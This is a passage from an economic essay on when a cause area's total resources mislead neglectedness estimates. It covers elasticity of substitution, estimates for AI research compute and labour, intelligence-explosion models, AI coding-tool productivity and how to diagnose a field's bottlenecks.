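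Accepting a rough total doesn't help much. In *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions* (1969), Franklin Fisher found that even approximate totals need Leontief's conditions to hold approximately, except for functions that behave more and more irregularly as the approximation improves. A good fit to past data is also only weak evidence that a total is accurate. Brown describes experiments in which Fisher simulated data for firms that broke the conditions. A Cobb-Douglas formula fitted to the totals still predicted wages well, provided labour's share of income stayed roughly constant.

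### The economist's reply

An economist could accept all of this and still defend the total, because the defence doesn't need any special production function. Suppose money can buy every input at a given price, and the people who spend it want as much output as possible. If the last dollar spent on compute achieved less than the last dollar spent on researchers, they would move a dollar from compute to researchers, and they would continue until the two were equal. With wᵢ as the price of input i, the result is

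(∂F/∂xᵢ) / wᵢ = λ for every input i

where λ is the extra output from one more dollar. With constant returns to scale, the marginal returns multiplied by the quantities add up to F. Replacing each marginal return with λwᵢ gives λR = F, so λ = F/R. An extra dollar therefore raises output by a fraction 1/R whichever input it buys, which is exactly what the neglectedness formula assumes.

This is true even when the inputs are strong complements. If the malaria field from the two-field example divided its 110 units equally between capital and labour, it would produce 5,500 at any σ, and one more unit of either input would add about 50 for any σ above zero. (At σ = 0 a lone unit would add nothing, but a matched pair would add 100.)

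The reply also gives a reason to expect the field to spend its resources well. At σ = 0.5, the field's mix of 100 units of capital and 10 of labour produces 1,818. Moving one unit from capital to labour would raise that to 1,980, a 9% gain without adding resources. If an imbalance is large enough to mislead outsiders about the value of the next dollar, insiders can notice it too and have every reason to correct it.

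A related result, Hicks's aggregation theorem, explains why the total can serve as a quantity. Goods whose relative prices stay the same can count as a single good, and total spending on them measures how much of it there is. *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital* sets out a version for a firm that can buy and sell some of its goods at given prices. The theorem restricts prices but not the production function, which may be why Brown, after finding that other methods of aggregation applied only under very narrow conditions, recommended it as the one that deserved attention. If compute becomes much cheaper relative to salaries, though, the same dollar total buys a different set of inputs, and comparing this year's total with last year's requires a separate price for each input.

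The reply holds only for small changes. The carbon field is perfectly balanced, with 30 units of each input. If σ is 0.5, adding six units, a tenth of the field's total, raises output by 10% when they are split equally between the inputs and by 9.1% when they all go into capital. Adding sixty units doubles output when they are split equally but raises it by only 50% when they all go into capital. So in a balanced field, one total is accurate enough for gifts below about a tenth of the budget.

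### Why growth accountants can add unlike inputs

Growth accounting is the branch of economics that divides a firm's or a country's growth into the part that comes from using more inputs and the part that comes from using them better. It has to add machine-hours to working hours, and it does so by weighting each input's growth by its share of total cost:

growth of total input = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

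where gᵢ is the growth rate of input i and sᵢ is its cost share. Economists call the result a Divisia index. Theil (1977), in *The Independent Inputs of Production*, derives a firm's demand for inputs in two steps, and in the first step, for a firm that minimises its costs, the change in output determines this index.

The justification is again that every resource gives an equal return per dollar. With constant returns to scale, this assumption lets cost shares stand in for output elasticities, as in the shortcut for companies that Hall and colleagues describe. If labour makes up 70% of a firm's costs and grows by 2%, while equipment makes up 30% and grows by 10%, total input grows by 4.4%. A resource total that uses constant prices would also grow by 4.4%, so a cause analyst who adds up a field's resources this way is doing growth accounting and relies on the same assumption.

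Growth accountants have some reason to make the assumption, since a firm that wastes money on the wrong inputs loses customers to firms that don't. They also know that it can fail in a recession, when a firm can't easily get rid of buildings and machines it no longer needs and keeps paying for inputs that add very little. If the equipment in the example has an elasticity of only 0.1 because much of it stands idle, the correct figure for input growth is 2.8%, and growth accountants would record the difference as a fall in productivity.

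The same issue arises for whole economies. In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) treat an economy's production function as the result of interactions among many different producers. When nothing distorts those interactions, they can calibrate the function from σ and each factor's share of income. But in a cause area, distortions are often the reason for asking about neglectedness.

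### Where the reply fails

Some inputs, such as government permission, have no price. A commenter under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* imagines a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China that foreign funding regulations prevent anyone from paying for. The same commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat for a competition but couldn't recommend it to donors because there seemed to be no organisations to give to. Money might eventually have created some, but the commenter didn't know how readily.

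A budget also leaves out public trust and unpaid work. Suppose inputs that nobody pays for account for half of a field's output elasticity, so the elasticities of the paid inputs add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Even if the field divides its money perfectly, an extra dollar then raises output by only 0.5/R, half of what the total implies.

The prices of other inputs are far from what they contribute. Brown shows that cost-based indexes go wrong when a buyer is large enough to affect the price of what it buys. Suppose a laboratory employs twenty researchers at $150,000 each and could attract one more only by raising everybody's pay to $151,000. The new researcher would cost $171,000 including the raises, so the laboratory stops hiring while an extra researcher would still add more than the salary. Labour's share of cost is then too low. The gap between pay and contribution can be larger at charities.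 If a salary scale keeps pay at $80,000 for people whose work is worth several times as much to the field, and few people will accept that pay, the accounts will show labour as a small input because it's cheap.

An analyst can't use figures built from cost shares to settle whether money is being spent badly. Brown makes this point about competition, noting that data built on the assumption that input markets are competitive give a biased answer about whether they are.

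The economist's reply also assumes that somebody moves money to where it is most useful. If donors did this perfectly between fields, every funded field would offer the same return, and neglectedness would be useless as a guide. Anyone who defends the total this way must therefore believe that money is allocated well within fields but not between them. That belief has some basis, because the head of a laboratory sees both the payroll and the compute bill, while nobody controls the budgets for both malaria and carbon, and donors disagree about which matters more. But nobody controls all the budgets in a field with fifty organisations and several large funders either, so one organisation can have unspent grants while another has good applicants it can't afford. The reply is therefore convincing for one well-run organisation but much less so for a field.

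### A test for each input

The size of the error is easy to calculate once we know the elasticities. Let the fraction of the problem solved be p = k ln F + c, as before, and let returns to scale be constant. Someone who relies on the total multiplies tractability by neglectedness and estimates the return to an extra dollar as k/R.

The true return depends on what the dollar buys. A dollar buys 1/wᵢ units of input i, and each unit raises output by a fraction eᵢ/xᵢ, where eᵢ is the output elasticity. The true return is therefore k·eᵢ/(wᵢxᵢ). Dividing it by the estimate gives

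true return / estimated return = eᵢR / (wᵢxᵢ) = eᵢ / sᵢ

where sᵢ = wᵢxᵢ/R is the input's share of the resource total. If an input has 60% of the elasticity and 60% of the total, the total is exactly right about it. A ratio of 3 means that an extra dollar's worth of the input achieves three times what the total implies.

In the malaria field, with equal prices per unit, labour is 9% of the total and capital is 91%. With Cobb-Douglas and equal weights, the total therefore undervalues labour by a factor of 5.5 and overvalues capital by a factor of about 1.8. At σ = 0.5, labour's elasticity equals capital's share and vice versa, so the total undervalues labour and overvalues capital by a factor of 10 each. In the carbon field, the total values both inputs correctly.

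The next table shows how the error grows as the mix gets worse. Weights and prices are still equal, so the best mix is one to one. The first number in each cell is the factor by which the total undervalues the scarce input, and the second is the factor by which it overvalues the plentiful one.

| Plentiful input : scarce input | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 : 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.25 and 1.2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
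| 3 : 1 | 1.5 and 1.2 | 2 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 |
| 10 : 1 | 2.6 and 1.2 | 5.5 and 1.8 | 10 and 10 |

When the imbalance is mild, the error is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of a field's spending. The total is seriously misleading only when the ratio of inputs is several times higher or lower than the best ratio, or when σ is low.

The total can undervalue an input only by a limited factor, but it can overvalue one by any factor. When the elasticities add up to 1, none of them can exceed 1, so eᵢ/sᵢ can't exceed 1/sᵢ. An input that makes up 9% of the total can therefore be worth at most 11 times the estimate, and one that makes up half can be worth at most twice the estimate. An analyst can calculate this limit from the accounts without knowing σ. But an elasticity can fall to zero, and then adding more of that input achieves nothing even though the estimate still shows a return.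 The average of the ratios, weighted by share, is always 1, so the total is still right for a gift that expands every input in its current proportion.

### A limiting factor and the curve for spending

An analyst can also defend a framework that counts only money by dropping the assumption of logarithmic returns and letting progress per dollar be any function of the dollars already spent. A limiting factor, of the kind Joey's post recommended looking for, would then appear as sharply diminishing returns beyond some level of spending. On this view, the usual framework already accounts for bottlenecks if the analyst draws the curve correctly.

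This is right for a donor. If the malaria field's labour stays at 10, σ is 0.5 and only capital grows, output is 1,000 with 10 units of capital, 1,667 with 50, 1,818 with 100 and 1,905 with 200. The curve flattens because there are too few workers, and its slope at 100 is 1.65, which is the marginal return to capital. A donor who had this curve could make the right decision without knowing that capital and labour are complements.

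A worker looking at the same curve would conclude that more resources achieve almost nothing in the field and go elsewhere, even though her own work would add about a hundred times as much as a unit of capital. She needs a curve that holds capital fixed and varies labour. Putting the correction into the tractability score doesn't help her, since a single score can't be 10 times higher for workers and 10 times lower for donors.

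The donor's curve also goes out of date when the other inputs change. If the field doubles its labour to 20, the slope at 100 units of capital rises from 1.65 to 5.6. The curve's horizontal axis must show capital, not the resource total, because the same total can produce different outputs. A total of 110 produces 1,818 if it consists of 100 units of capital and 10 of labour, but 5,500 if it consists of 55 of each. An analyst who fits a curve to a field's past budgets will usually confuse capital with the total, because most fields hired people as their budgets grew.

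### Whether the error matters when comparing causes

Importance varies far more between causes than any of these ratios. Kwa mentions that malaria kills about a thousand times as many people as the nerve disease ALS. On the 80,000 Hours scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, the Cobb-Douglas error for labour in the malaria field is about one and a half points, and the error at σ = 0.5 is two. Both are smaller than the four-point difference at which the organisation's staff become reasonably confident in a comparison.

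The error can change a ranking only if it is larger than the gap between the two fields' scores. If importance and tractability are equal, the total favors the carbon field by a factor of 110/60, or about 1.8. For workers, an error of a factor of 5.5 reverses that ranking, but it would not reverse a hundredfold gap.

Global health gets more than 3,000 times as much spending as factory farming. Under the limit on undervaluation, no input's return per dollar can be higher than k divided by what the field spends on that input. If factory farming has a balanced mix of inputs, and the two problems are otherwise equal, global health could offer the better return only on an input that gets less than $100 million of its $300 billion a year. Some rare speciality might qualify, but doctors, drugs and general funding would not.

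Errors in two fields can also combine. Suppose a donor compares a field that has ten times too much money for its staff with one that has ten times too many staff for its money. At σ = 0.5, the total overvalues a donation to the overfunded field and undervalues a donation to the overstaffed one, by a factor of 10 each. The comparison is then off by a factor of 100, which uses up the whole four-point margin.

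Small fields need more care than the averages suggest, because the total can overvalue an input by any amount. Kwa argues that tractability rarely differs by more than a factor of 100. In his baseline, doubling resources solves 10% of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to solve the same 10%, and he finds that hard to believe of most solvable problems. This argument is reasonable when every input doubles, but it gives less assurance when only one does. In the malaria field at σ = 0.5, ten doublings of capital alone raise output by less than 10%, and under logarithmic returns they achieve about a seventh of what a single doubling of both inputs would.

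So a total is good enough for a first pass through a long list of causes whose scores differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. It's much less reliable for choosing among the few left, since their scores are often similar and a factor of five can change the choice. It can't help with a choice inside one field. If someone is deciding whether to work on malaria or earn money to donate to it, importance and R are the same for both options, so the answer depends on how much they could give and on the ratio eᵢ/sᵢ for each input.

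## Estimating how well one input replaces another

A foundation that plans to multiply a field's budget needs an estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) as well as the current output elasticities. Economists usually estimate σ by watching what organisations buy when prices change.

### Inferring σ from prices and purchases

Suppose a company does research with compute K, which costs r per unit, and labour L, which costs w per unit. When the company divides its money between them in the best way, the ratio of marginal returns equals the ratio of prices. In the CES formula, with weights a_K and a_L, this means

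(a_L/a_K) · (K/L)^(1/σ) = w/r

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(a_K/a_L)

The last term is a constant, so this is a straight line with slope σ. An analyst who has prices and quantities for several years can estimate σ by regression. When the price of labour doubles relative to that of compute, the compute-to-labour ratio is multiplied by 2^σ. It rises about sixfold if σ is 2.58, doubles if σ is 1, rises by 41% if σ is 0.5, and stays the same if σ is 0.

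This method assumes that companies minimise their costs, the same assumption that makes a resource total accurate. But mistakes bias σ only if they change along with prices. If a company always buys half as much compute per researcher as it should, the regression line is lower but its slope is the same. A chip shortage that stopped companies from buying compute just as its listed price fell would bias σ, making compute look like a worse substitute for labour than it is.

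In a field where nobody manages the mix of inputs, an assessor can learn very little about σ from purchases. The assessor then has to use an estimate based on organisations that do similar work and respond to prices.

### Four AI companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu apply this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their main regressions use 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list for the four companies add up to only 25. They assume that AI systems did none of the research themselves in this period.

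Some of the data are much better than others. Average wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for other companies and years. Headcounts include operations staff, which doesn't bias the estimate if the proportion of researchers stayed constant. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for their speed.

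The least reliable figure is research compute, the compute used for experiments. The companies don't publish it, so Whitfill and Wu estimate it as one third of the compute used to train each company's models. The fraction comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they apply it to every company in every year.

The table gives their estimates of σ for both their measures of compute: the raw quantity and the number of experiments at the scale of a company's largest models. Standard errors are in brackets.

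| Data and method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

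A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so companies seem to have to use frontier-scale experiments and labour in fixed proportions. In the main raw-compute estimate, compute and labour look like good substitutes.

The last row deals with a possible confusion of cause and effect. If researchers became better at using compute, companies might pay them more and also buy more compute for each one, even if neither input could replace the other. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the regression using only the part of the price ratio that local wages for skilled workers predict, and the results change little.

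They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimate is less robust than that suggests. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 implies complements, but this estimate is too close to 1 to rule out substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

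The two main estimates differ because they count compute in different units, not because of sampling error. Whitfill and Wu also calculate larger standard errors by simulation, 0.66 for the raw-compute estimate and 0.42 for the other. Even with these, the first estimate is significantly above 1 and the second is significantly below it.

In a hypothetical example, a company's workforce grows tenfold over ten years, its wages double, and the price of compute falls to a tenth of its starting level. The company's research compute and the size of its largest model both grow 10,000-fold.

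If we count raw compute, labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and the company has responded by using 1,000 times as much compute per worker. σ therefore appears to be ln 1,000 / ln 20, or about 2.3.

If we count compute in frontier-scale experiments, each experiment needs 10,000 times as much compute as before at a tenth of the price, so it costs 1,000 times as much. Labour has therefore become 500 times cheaper relative to experiments. The company can run only as many experiments as it could at the start, so the number per worker has fallen to a tenth. Since ln 10 / ln 500 is 0.37, σ appears to be 0.37. The company hardly replaced experiments with labour, even though experiments became far more expensive.

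In both calculations, the company's spending on compute grew 1,000-fold and its wage bill 20-fold, so compute's share rose relative to wages. An input whose share of spending rises looks like a substitute if it got relatively cheaper and a complement if it got relatively more expensive. Whether the price of compute fell or rose depends on the choice of unit.

Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute causes another problem, because it means the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run never changes. The frontier regression also holds training compute fixed, which fixes research compute, so only changes in headcount can affect its estimate of σ. This regression fits the data better, explaining 98% of the variation against 86%, but that is weak evidence in its favour because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

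A better argument against the raw-compute version is that adding training compute to the regression moves σ from 2.58 to about zero. If raw compute were the right unit, this addition shouldn't change σ. Whitfill and Wu make this point, but they also note that the raw-compute version has better data, and they don't choose between the two versions.

Anyone who uses one of these values has to use the same unit as the original estimate. Suppose compute and labour each have an output elasticity of 0.5 in some company. Doubling its researchers alone would raise research output by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by nothing if σ is 0. The higher value is more plausible for work in which results from small experiments hold for large models, and the lower one for work that has to be repeated at the largest scale before anyone can trust it. A field that does both kinds of work needs a separate calculation for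 each.

### Bottlenecks in labour, compute and data

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the 2025 findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine authors. The paper models what happens when AI systems help improve AI, including which inputs could hold this process back.

Human labour could be a bottleneck if AI systems can do only some parts of research, for example if they can write code but have poor judgement about which experiments to run. Each additional copy of them would then add less unless the number of human researchers also grew. Compute could be a bottleneck if new ideas need large experiments to test them. A shortage of good data could also slow progress, although Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most improvements in algorithms get more out of the same data, in which case data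 would not be a bottleneck.

One analysis of AI progress uses current output elasticities, inferred from shares of spending, instead of choosing a value of σ for these inputs. It says the form of the production function isn't obvious, partly because nobody understands well how AI researchers differ from human ones. It estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, raised research effort by at least 15%. A rough calculation in the same analysis, based on engineers' own reports, puts the increase at about 9% per point in recent years.

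That comparison works without σ only because it describes a single moment. Cunningham and colleagues explain that σ, which measures how well labour and compute replace each other, determines how fast the 9% would fall if experiments ran short of compute. They also report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Part of a company's research labour now runs on compute, so a σ estimated from human staff up to 2024 may not describe the trade-off in 2026.

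The paper also casts doubt on the one-third assumption. It cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of 9:1, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed 1:3. If the ratio had always been 9:1, all their figures for research compute would be too low by the same factor of 27, so σ wouldn't change. But if the ratio rose from 1:3 to 9:1 over the period, the estimates could be badly wrong. In the invented example, such a rise would change the two values of σ from 2.3 and 0.37 to 3.4 and −0.16. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) suspect that total research and development compute is a more accurate measure than experimental compute inferred from training runs.

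### Values that models assume

Many other values of σ in this debate are assumptions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into tasks and assumes that the tasks are complements. He argues that if researchers' efforts simply added up, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is a good reason to reject perfect substitution, but it doesn't show that σ is below 1.

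Tadepalli's main value is 0.61, which he takes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and he tries values from 0 to 0.83. He finds that σ accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress would become explosive. This doesn't mean that σ matters little in general. In his model, an explosion needs two conditions, and σ appears in only one of them:

k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R) > 1

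- g_h is the growth rate of the longest tasks AI can do.
- s is the share of that growth that comes from better software.
- k describes how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths.
- g_R is the growth rate of research staff.

With his main values, the left side is 3.45, and it would still be 1.35 if σ were 0. The condition therefore holds at every σ he considers, as long as the other values stay the same. He doesn't try a σ above 1, and he leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

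Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a blog post in which Epoch said it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. As an example from elsewhere, Epoch cited the σ of 0.7 that economists measured between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Using that value for AI research assumes that compute and researchers substitute for each other as readily as machines and factory workers do. If labour and compute each had an elasticity of 0.5, a σ of 0.7 would mean that unlimited labour could raise research output to at most five times its current level.

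### Writing code and releasing software

Charles Jones, whose weak-link model of development was mentioned earlier, has also applied the idea to AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) summarises his argument that if the tasks AI takes over are complements to the tasks people still do, even complete automation of some tasks raises output by only a finite amount. The limit is the ceiling for complements given earlier. At σ = 0.25, unlimited automation raises output by at most 26% if the automated tasks have an output elasticity of 0.5, and can slightly more than double it if their elasticity is 0.9.

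Demirer and colleagues test this on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compare developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a finished version for users.

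| AI tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents that a developer supervises | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | none by construction |

The separate effects add up to an increase of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. Part of this gap comes from how the study measures output, because agents that work alone can't publish a release themselves. Without these agents, commits still rise by about 145%.

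Demirer and colleagues look at how a gain in one input spreads through production, so their method doesn't need prices. They find that the pattern is consistent with a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort that goes into the next. But a single stage isn't enough to identify σ. Developers with supervised agents changed 8.4 times as many lines of code and 2.9 times as many files, which fits a σ of 1 if lines have an output elasticity of 0.5, but also a σ of 0.25 if that elasticity is 0.96.

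Data from several stages can identify σ if the stages share the same σ and the same elasticity. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the same fraction of the logarithmic gain passes through every stage. With complements, the first stage absorbs most of the gain and later stages absorb less of what remains. The autocomplete results only roughly fit the pattern for complements. About 35% of the gain passes from lines to files, 75% from files to commits, 34% from commits to pull requests, and over 90% from pull requests to releases.

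Another possible reason for the gap is that developers who write more code put more into each release instead of publishing more often, which a count of releases would miss. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, where they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which.

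I expect better data to show the gap too, because it is large and appears with more than one kind of tool. I am less sure of the value 0.25, because it also depends on the model of production. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software.

### Experiments that would measure σ directly

The most convincing evidence would come from randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues list this experiment among the data they would like AI companies to provide, but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

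Two existing experiments come close to this but measure other things. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well people and AI systems choose experiments. The researcher changes from run to run, but every run has a budget of 40 GPU hours, and a separate AI agent writes the code. Repeating the comparison with 20 and 80 GPU hours would begin to show how far better judgement can replace compute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* does vary compute at random, but only the compute used to train the AI model that helps each professional. This changes the quality of the professional's assistant, not the compute available for the professional's own experiments.

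Estimates would also improve if companies tracked compute as a share of their research and development spending, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes. If compute gets cheaper relative to labour and its share rises, σ would normally be above 1. But the share would also rise if AI took over tasks that people used to do, which is the change the proposed measure is meant to detect, so an analyst would have to separate the two causes.

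All the estimates above concern AI development, software or manufacturing, not AI safety research, philanthropy or science in general. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) asks how science should divide its funds between people and computation, but leaves the question open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that abundant AI labour would speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. This suggests that σ differs between fields, but doesn't provide estimates of it.

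### What to do without an estimate

An assessor without data can start with the easiest method Cunningham and colleagues propose, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The question works for any two inputs, as long as respondents understand that everything else stays the same. If one input is money for purchases other than staff, they must assume they can't use it to hire anyone. Interviews and funders' reports can provide some of the answers.

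The three answers, each written as a multiple of current output, show whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. In a CES formula with two inputs, they are complements if the product of the two answers for doubling one input alone is smaller than the answer for doubling both, and substitutes if it is larger. If doubling researchers would multiply output by 1.3, doubling compute by 1.4, and doubling both by 2, the product is 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82. This is less than 2, so the inputs are complements, and solving the formula gives a σ of about 0.56.

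Estimates of σ based on managers' answers are too imprecise to trust even to the first decimal place. Suppose doubling both inputs doubles output, and a manager thinks doubling either one alone would multiply output by the same factor. A factor of 1.3 implies a σ of about 0.4, 1.4 implies about 0.9, and 1.5 implies perfect substitutes. Few managers could reliably tell a 30% gain from a 50% gain in a hypothetical situation. Asking about ten times as much of an input would make the implied factors differ more, but managers have even less experience of increases that large.

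It is safer to use the answer about doubling to estimate the current output elasticity, and to repeat the calculation for a range of σ. If doubling an input would multiply output by g, and returns to scale are constant, the elasticity is

e = (g^ρ − 1) / (2^ρ − 1), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

or ln g / ln 2 when σ is 1. Dividing e by the input's share of the resource total shows how far the total misjudges it.

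Suppose a field spends 60% of its resources on non-staff purchases and 40% on staff. Its managers think doubling the purchases, with the same staff, would raise output by 20%. The next table shows what follows from this estimate. The middle columns give the true return to an extra dollar as a multiple of the return the total implies.

| σ | Elasticity of purchases | Return to purchases | Return to staff | Output with ten times the purchases |
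|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 2.58 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.2 |

The elasticity is higher when σ is low because the gains from extra purchases fade quickly, so the first few dollars must add a lot for a doubling to add 20% in total.

For a small donor or a single worker, an extra dollar's worth of staff adds more than an extra dollar of purchases in every row except the last. This reverses only if σ is below about 0.17, so the assessor only needs to know whether the field is close to fixed proportions, not whether σ is 0.5 or 2.58. People who work in the field may well know whether it is. The value of σ matters even less when their answers are more extreme. For example, if doubling the purchases would achieve nothing, the elasticity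 of purchases is zero at any σ above zero.

If a foundation plans to multiply the purchases by ten, output could rise by 180% or by 20%, and the managers' answer can't narrow this down. The foundation could increase the purchases in steps and measure the gain from each, which would gradually reveal σ. Or it could expand staff and purchases together, because with constant returns to scale, doubling both doubles output whatever σ is.

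## Finding the bottleneck in a working field

Asking managers what they would achieve with twice as much of an input only works for inputs that somebody thinks to ask about. A field that has existed for some years leaves other evidence of what it lacks, such as unspent money, unfilled jobs and rejected applicants. An assessor can use this evidence to look for the bottleneck, which is the input where an extra dollar's worth would now add the most progress.

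### What a field might be short of

80,000 Hours popularised the term "talent gap" for a cause that needs people more than money, notably in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). The term made it sound as if any talented person could help, and the organisation partly blamed itself for the confusion. In 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018), it proposed asking which of eight things a problem most lacks:

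- funding
- insights, meaning new ideas about how to solve the problem
- awareness and support
- political capital
- coordination, meaning how well existing resources work together
- community building, meaning finding others who want to work on the problem
- logistics and operations, meaning the ability to run programmes at scale
- leadership and management, meaning the ability to form concrete plans and carry them out

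This is a better checklist than "money or talent", but its eight items don't translate directly into inputs. Coordination belongs in the productivity term of the production function, because it describes how much a field gets out of its inputs. Community building is a way to get more people. The list omits compute and includes researchers only through the insights they produce, so an assessor of AI safety has to add both.

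The list also allows for bottlenecks other than money and talent. In a 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, several organisations reported that they were short of neither funding nor skilled staff. They might have lacked something else, such as managers or a clear plan.

### Why a small quantity isn't a shortage

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem, because such countries lack many things at once and their governments have the political strength to fix only a few. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, recommend looking for the most "binding" constraint and dealing with that. They write the effect on welfare, u, of a small change in one distortion, such as a tax or a trade restriction, as

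du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σ λᵢ · ∂gapᵢ/∂τⱼ

Here τⱼ is the size of the distortion and λⱼ is the direct benefit of making it slightly smaller. Each gap is the difference between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who do it, so the sum captures side effects on other distorted activities. These side effects can outweigh the benefit. For example, a country that cuts its steel tariff but still protects its car makers may draw even more resources into a car industry that is already too large. Nobody can usually calculate the side effects in advance, so Hausmann and colleagues advise governments to target the distortion with the largest λ, where side effects are least likely to cancel the gain.

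Research fields have side effects of this kind too. Five new trainees help a team whose senior staff have time to spare, but in an overstretched team they take their supervisors away from research.

Hausmann and colleagues look at prices to find the largest λ. Brazil and El Salvador both grew slowly around 2000, and both had low savings, low investment and little schooling. But in 1998 Brazil's real overnight interest rate was more than 30%, and its foreign debt had reached 460% of its exports. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of sixteen Latin American countries, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because they had more money than borrowers at home wanted. The return on schooling in Brazil was about the highest in Latin America, while in El Salvador it was below average. Brazil was therefore short of savings and perhaps of education, while El Salvador was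 short of investments worth making, a difference that measuring quantities alone would have missed.

A large rise in remittances from El Salvador's emigrants also provided something close to an experiment. If a lack of savings had been holding back investment, the extra money should have raised it. Instead, domestic savings fell by almost as much as remittances rose, and investment hardly changed.

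Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, developed for factories in the 1980s, finds the bottleneck by looking at queues instead of prices. Half-finished goods pile up in front of the slowest machine, and the machines after it stand idle. Goldratt advised managers to find this machine, get as much as possible out of it, make the rest of the factory work at its pace, and only then buy more capacity. They should then start again, because the constraint will have moved. His claim that an hour saved at any other machine is worth nothing depends on inputs being needed in fixed proportions, so it is too strong for most research fields. But his sequence of steps is useful, since using a scarce input better is often easier than getting more of it.

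### Queues, pay and past increases

The equivalent of Goldratt's pile of goods in a field is a queue for one input while another sits idle. If trainees are waiting for supervisors while grants lie unspent, the field probably has enough trainees and money but too few supervisors. The evidence is weaker if the idle input is the wrong kind or if someone is holding it back deliberately, as a foundation might if it expects better opportunities later.

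In a working field, salaries are the closest equivalent to interest rates in the El Salvador example. In 2015, 80,000 Hours defined a cause as short of a type of worker if adding one would create much more progress than adding the worker's salary in funding. It suggested asking leaders how much funding they would trade for a hire. When it asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher, the lowest answer was around £100,000 and two were in the millions.

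Such answers tend to exaggerate the case for hiring. The next person an employer can find may not be especially good and, as 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2018, recruiting takes time and may fail. An organisation can therefore value its recent hires highly without making hiring its top priority. Pay also understates the cost of a hire if everyone else has to get a raise, as in the earlier laboratory example, so an assessor should divide the hire's contribution by the full cost.

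The best evidence on whether an input is the bottleneck is what happened the last time the field got more of it. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled its staff in a year, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring in the field. Coefficient Giving reports that the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, with about the same impact per dollar. The extra staff seem to have had a large effect, unlike El Salvador's remittances.

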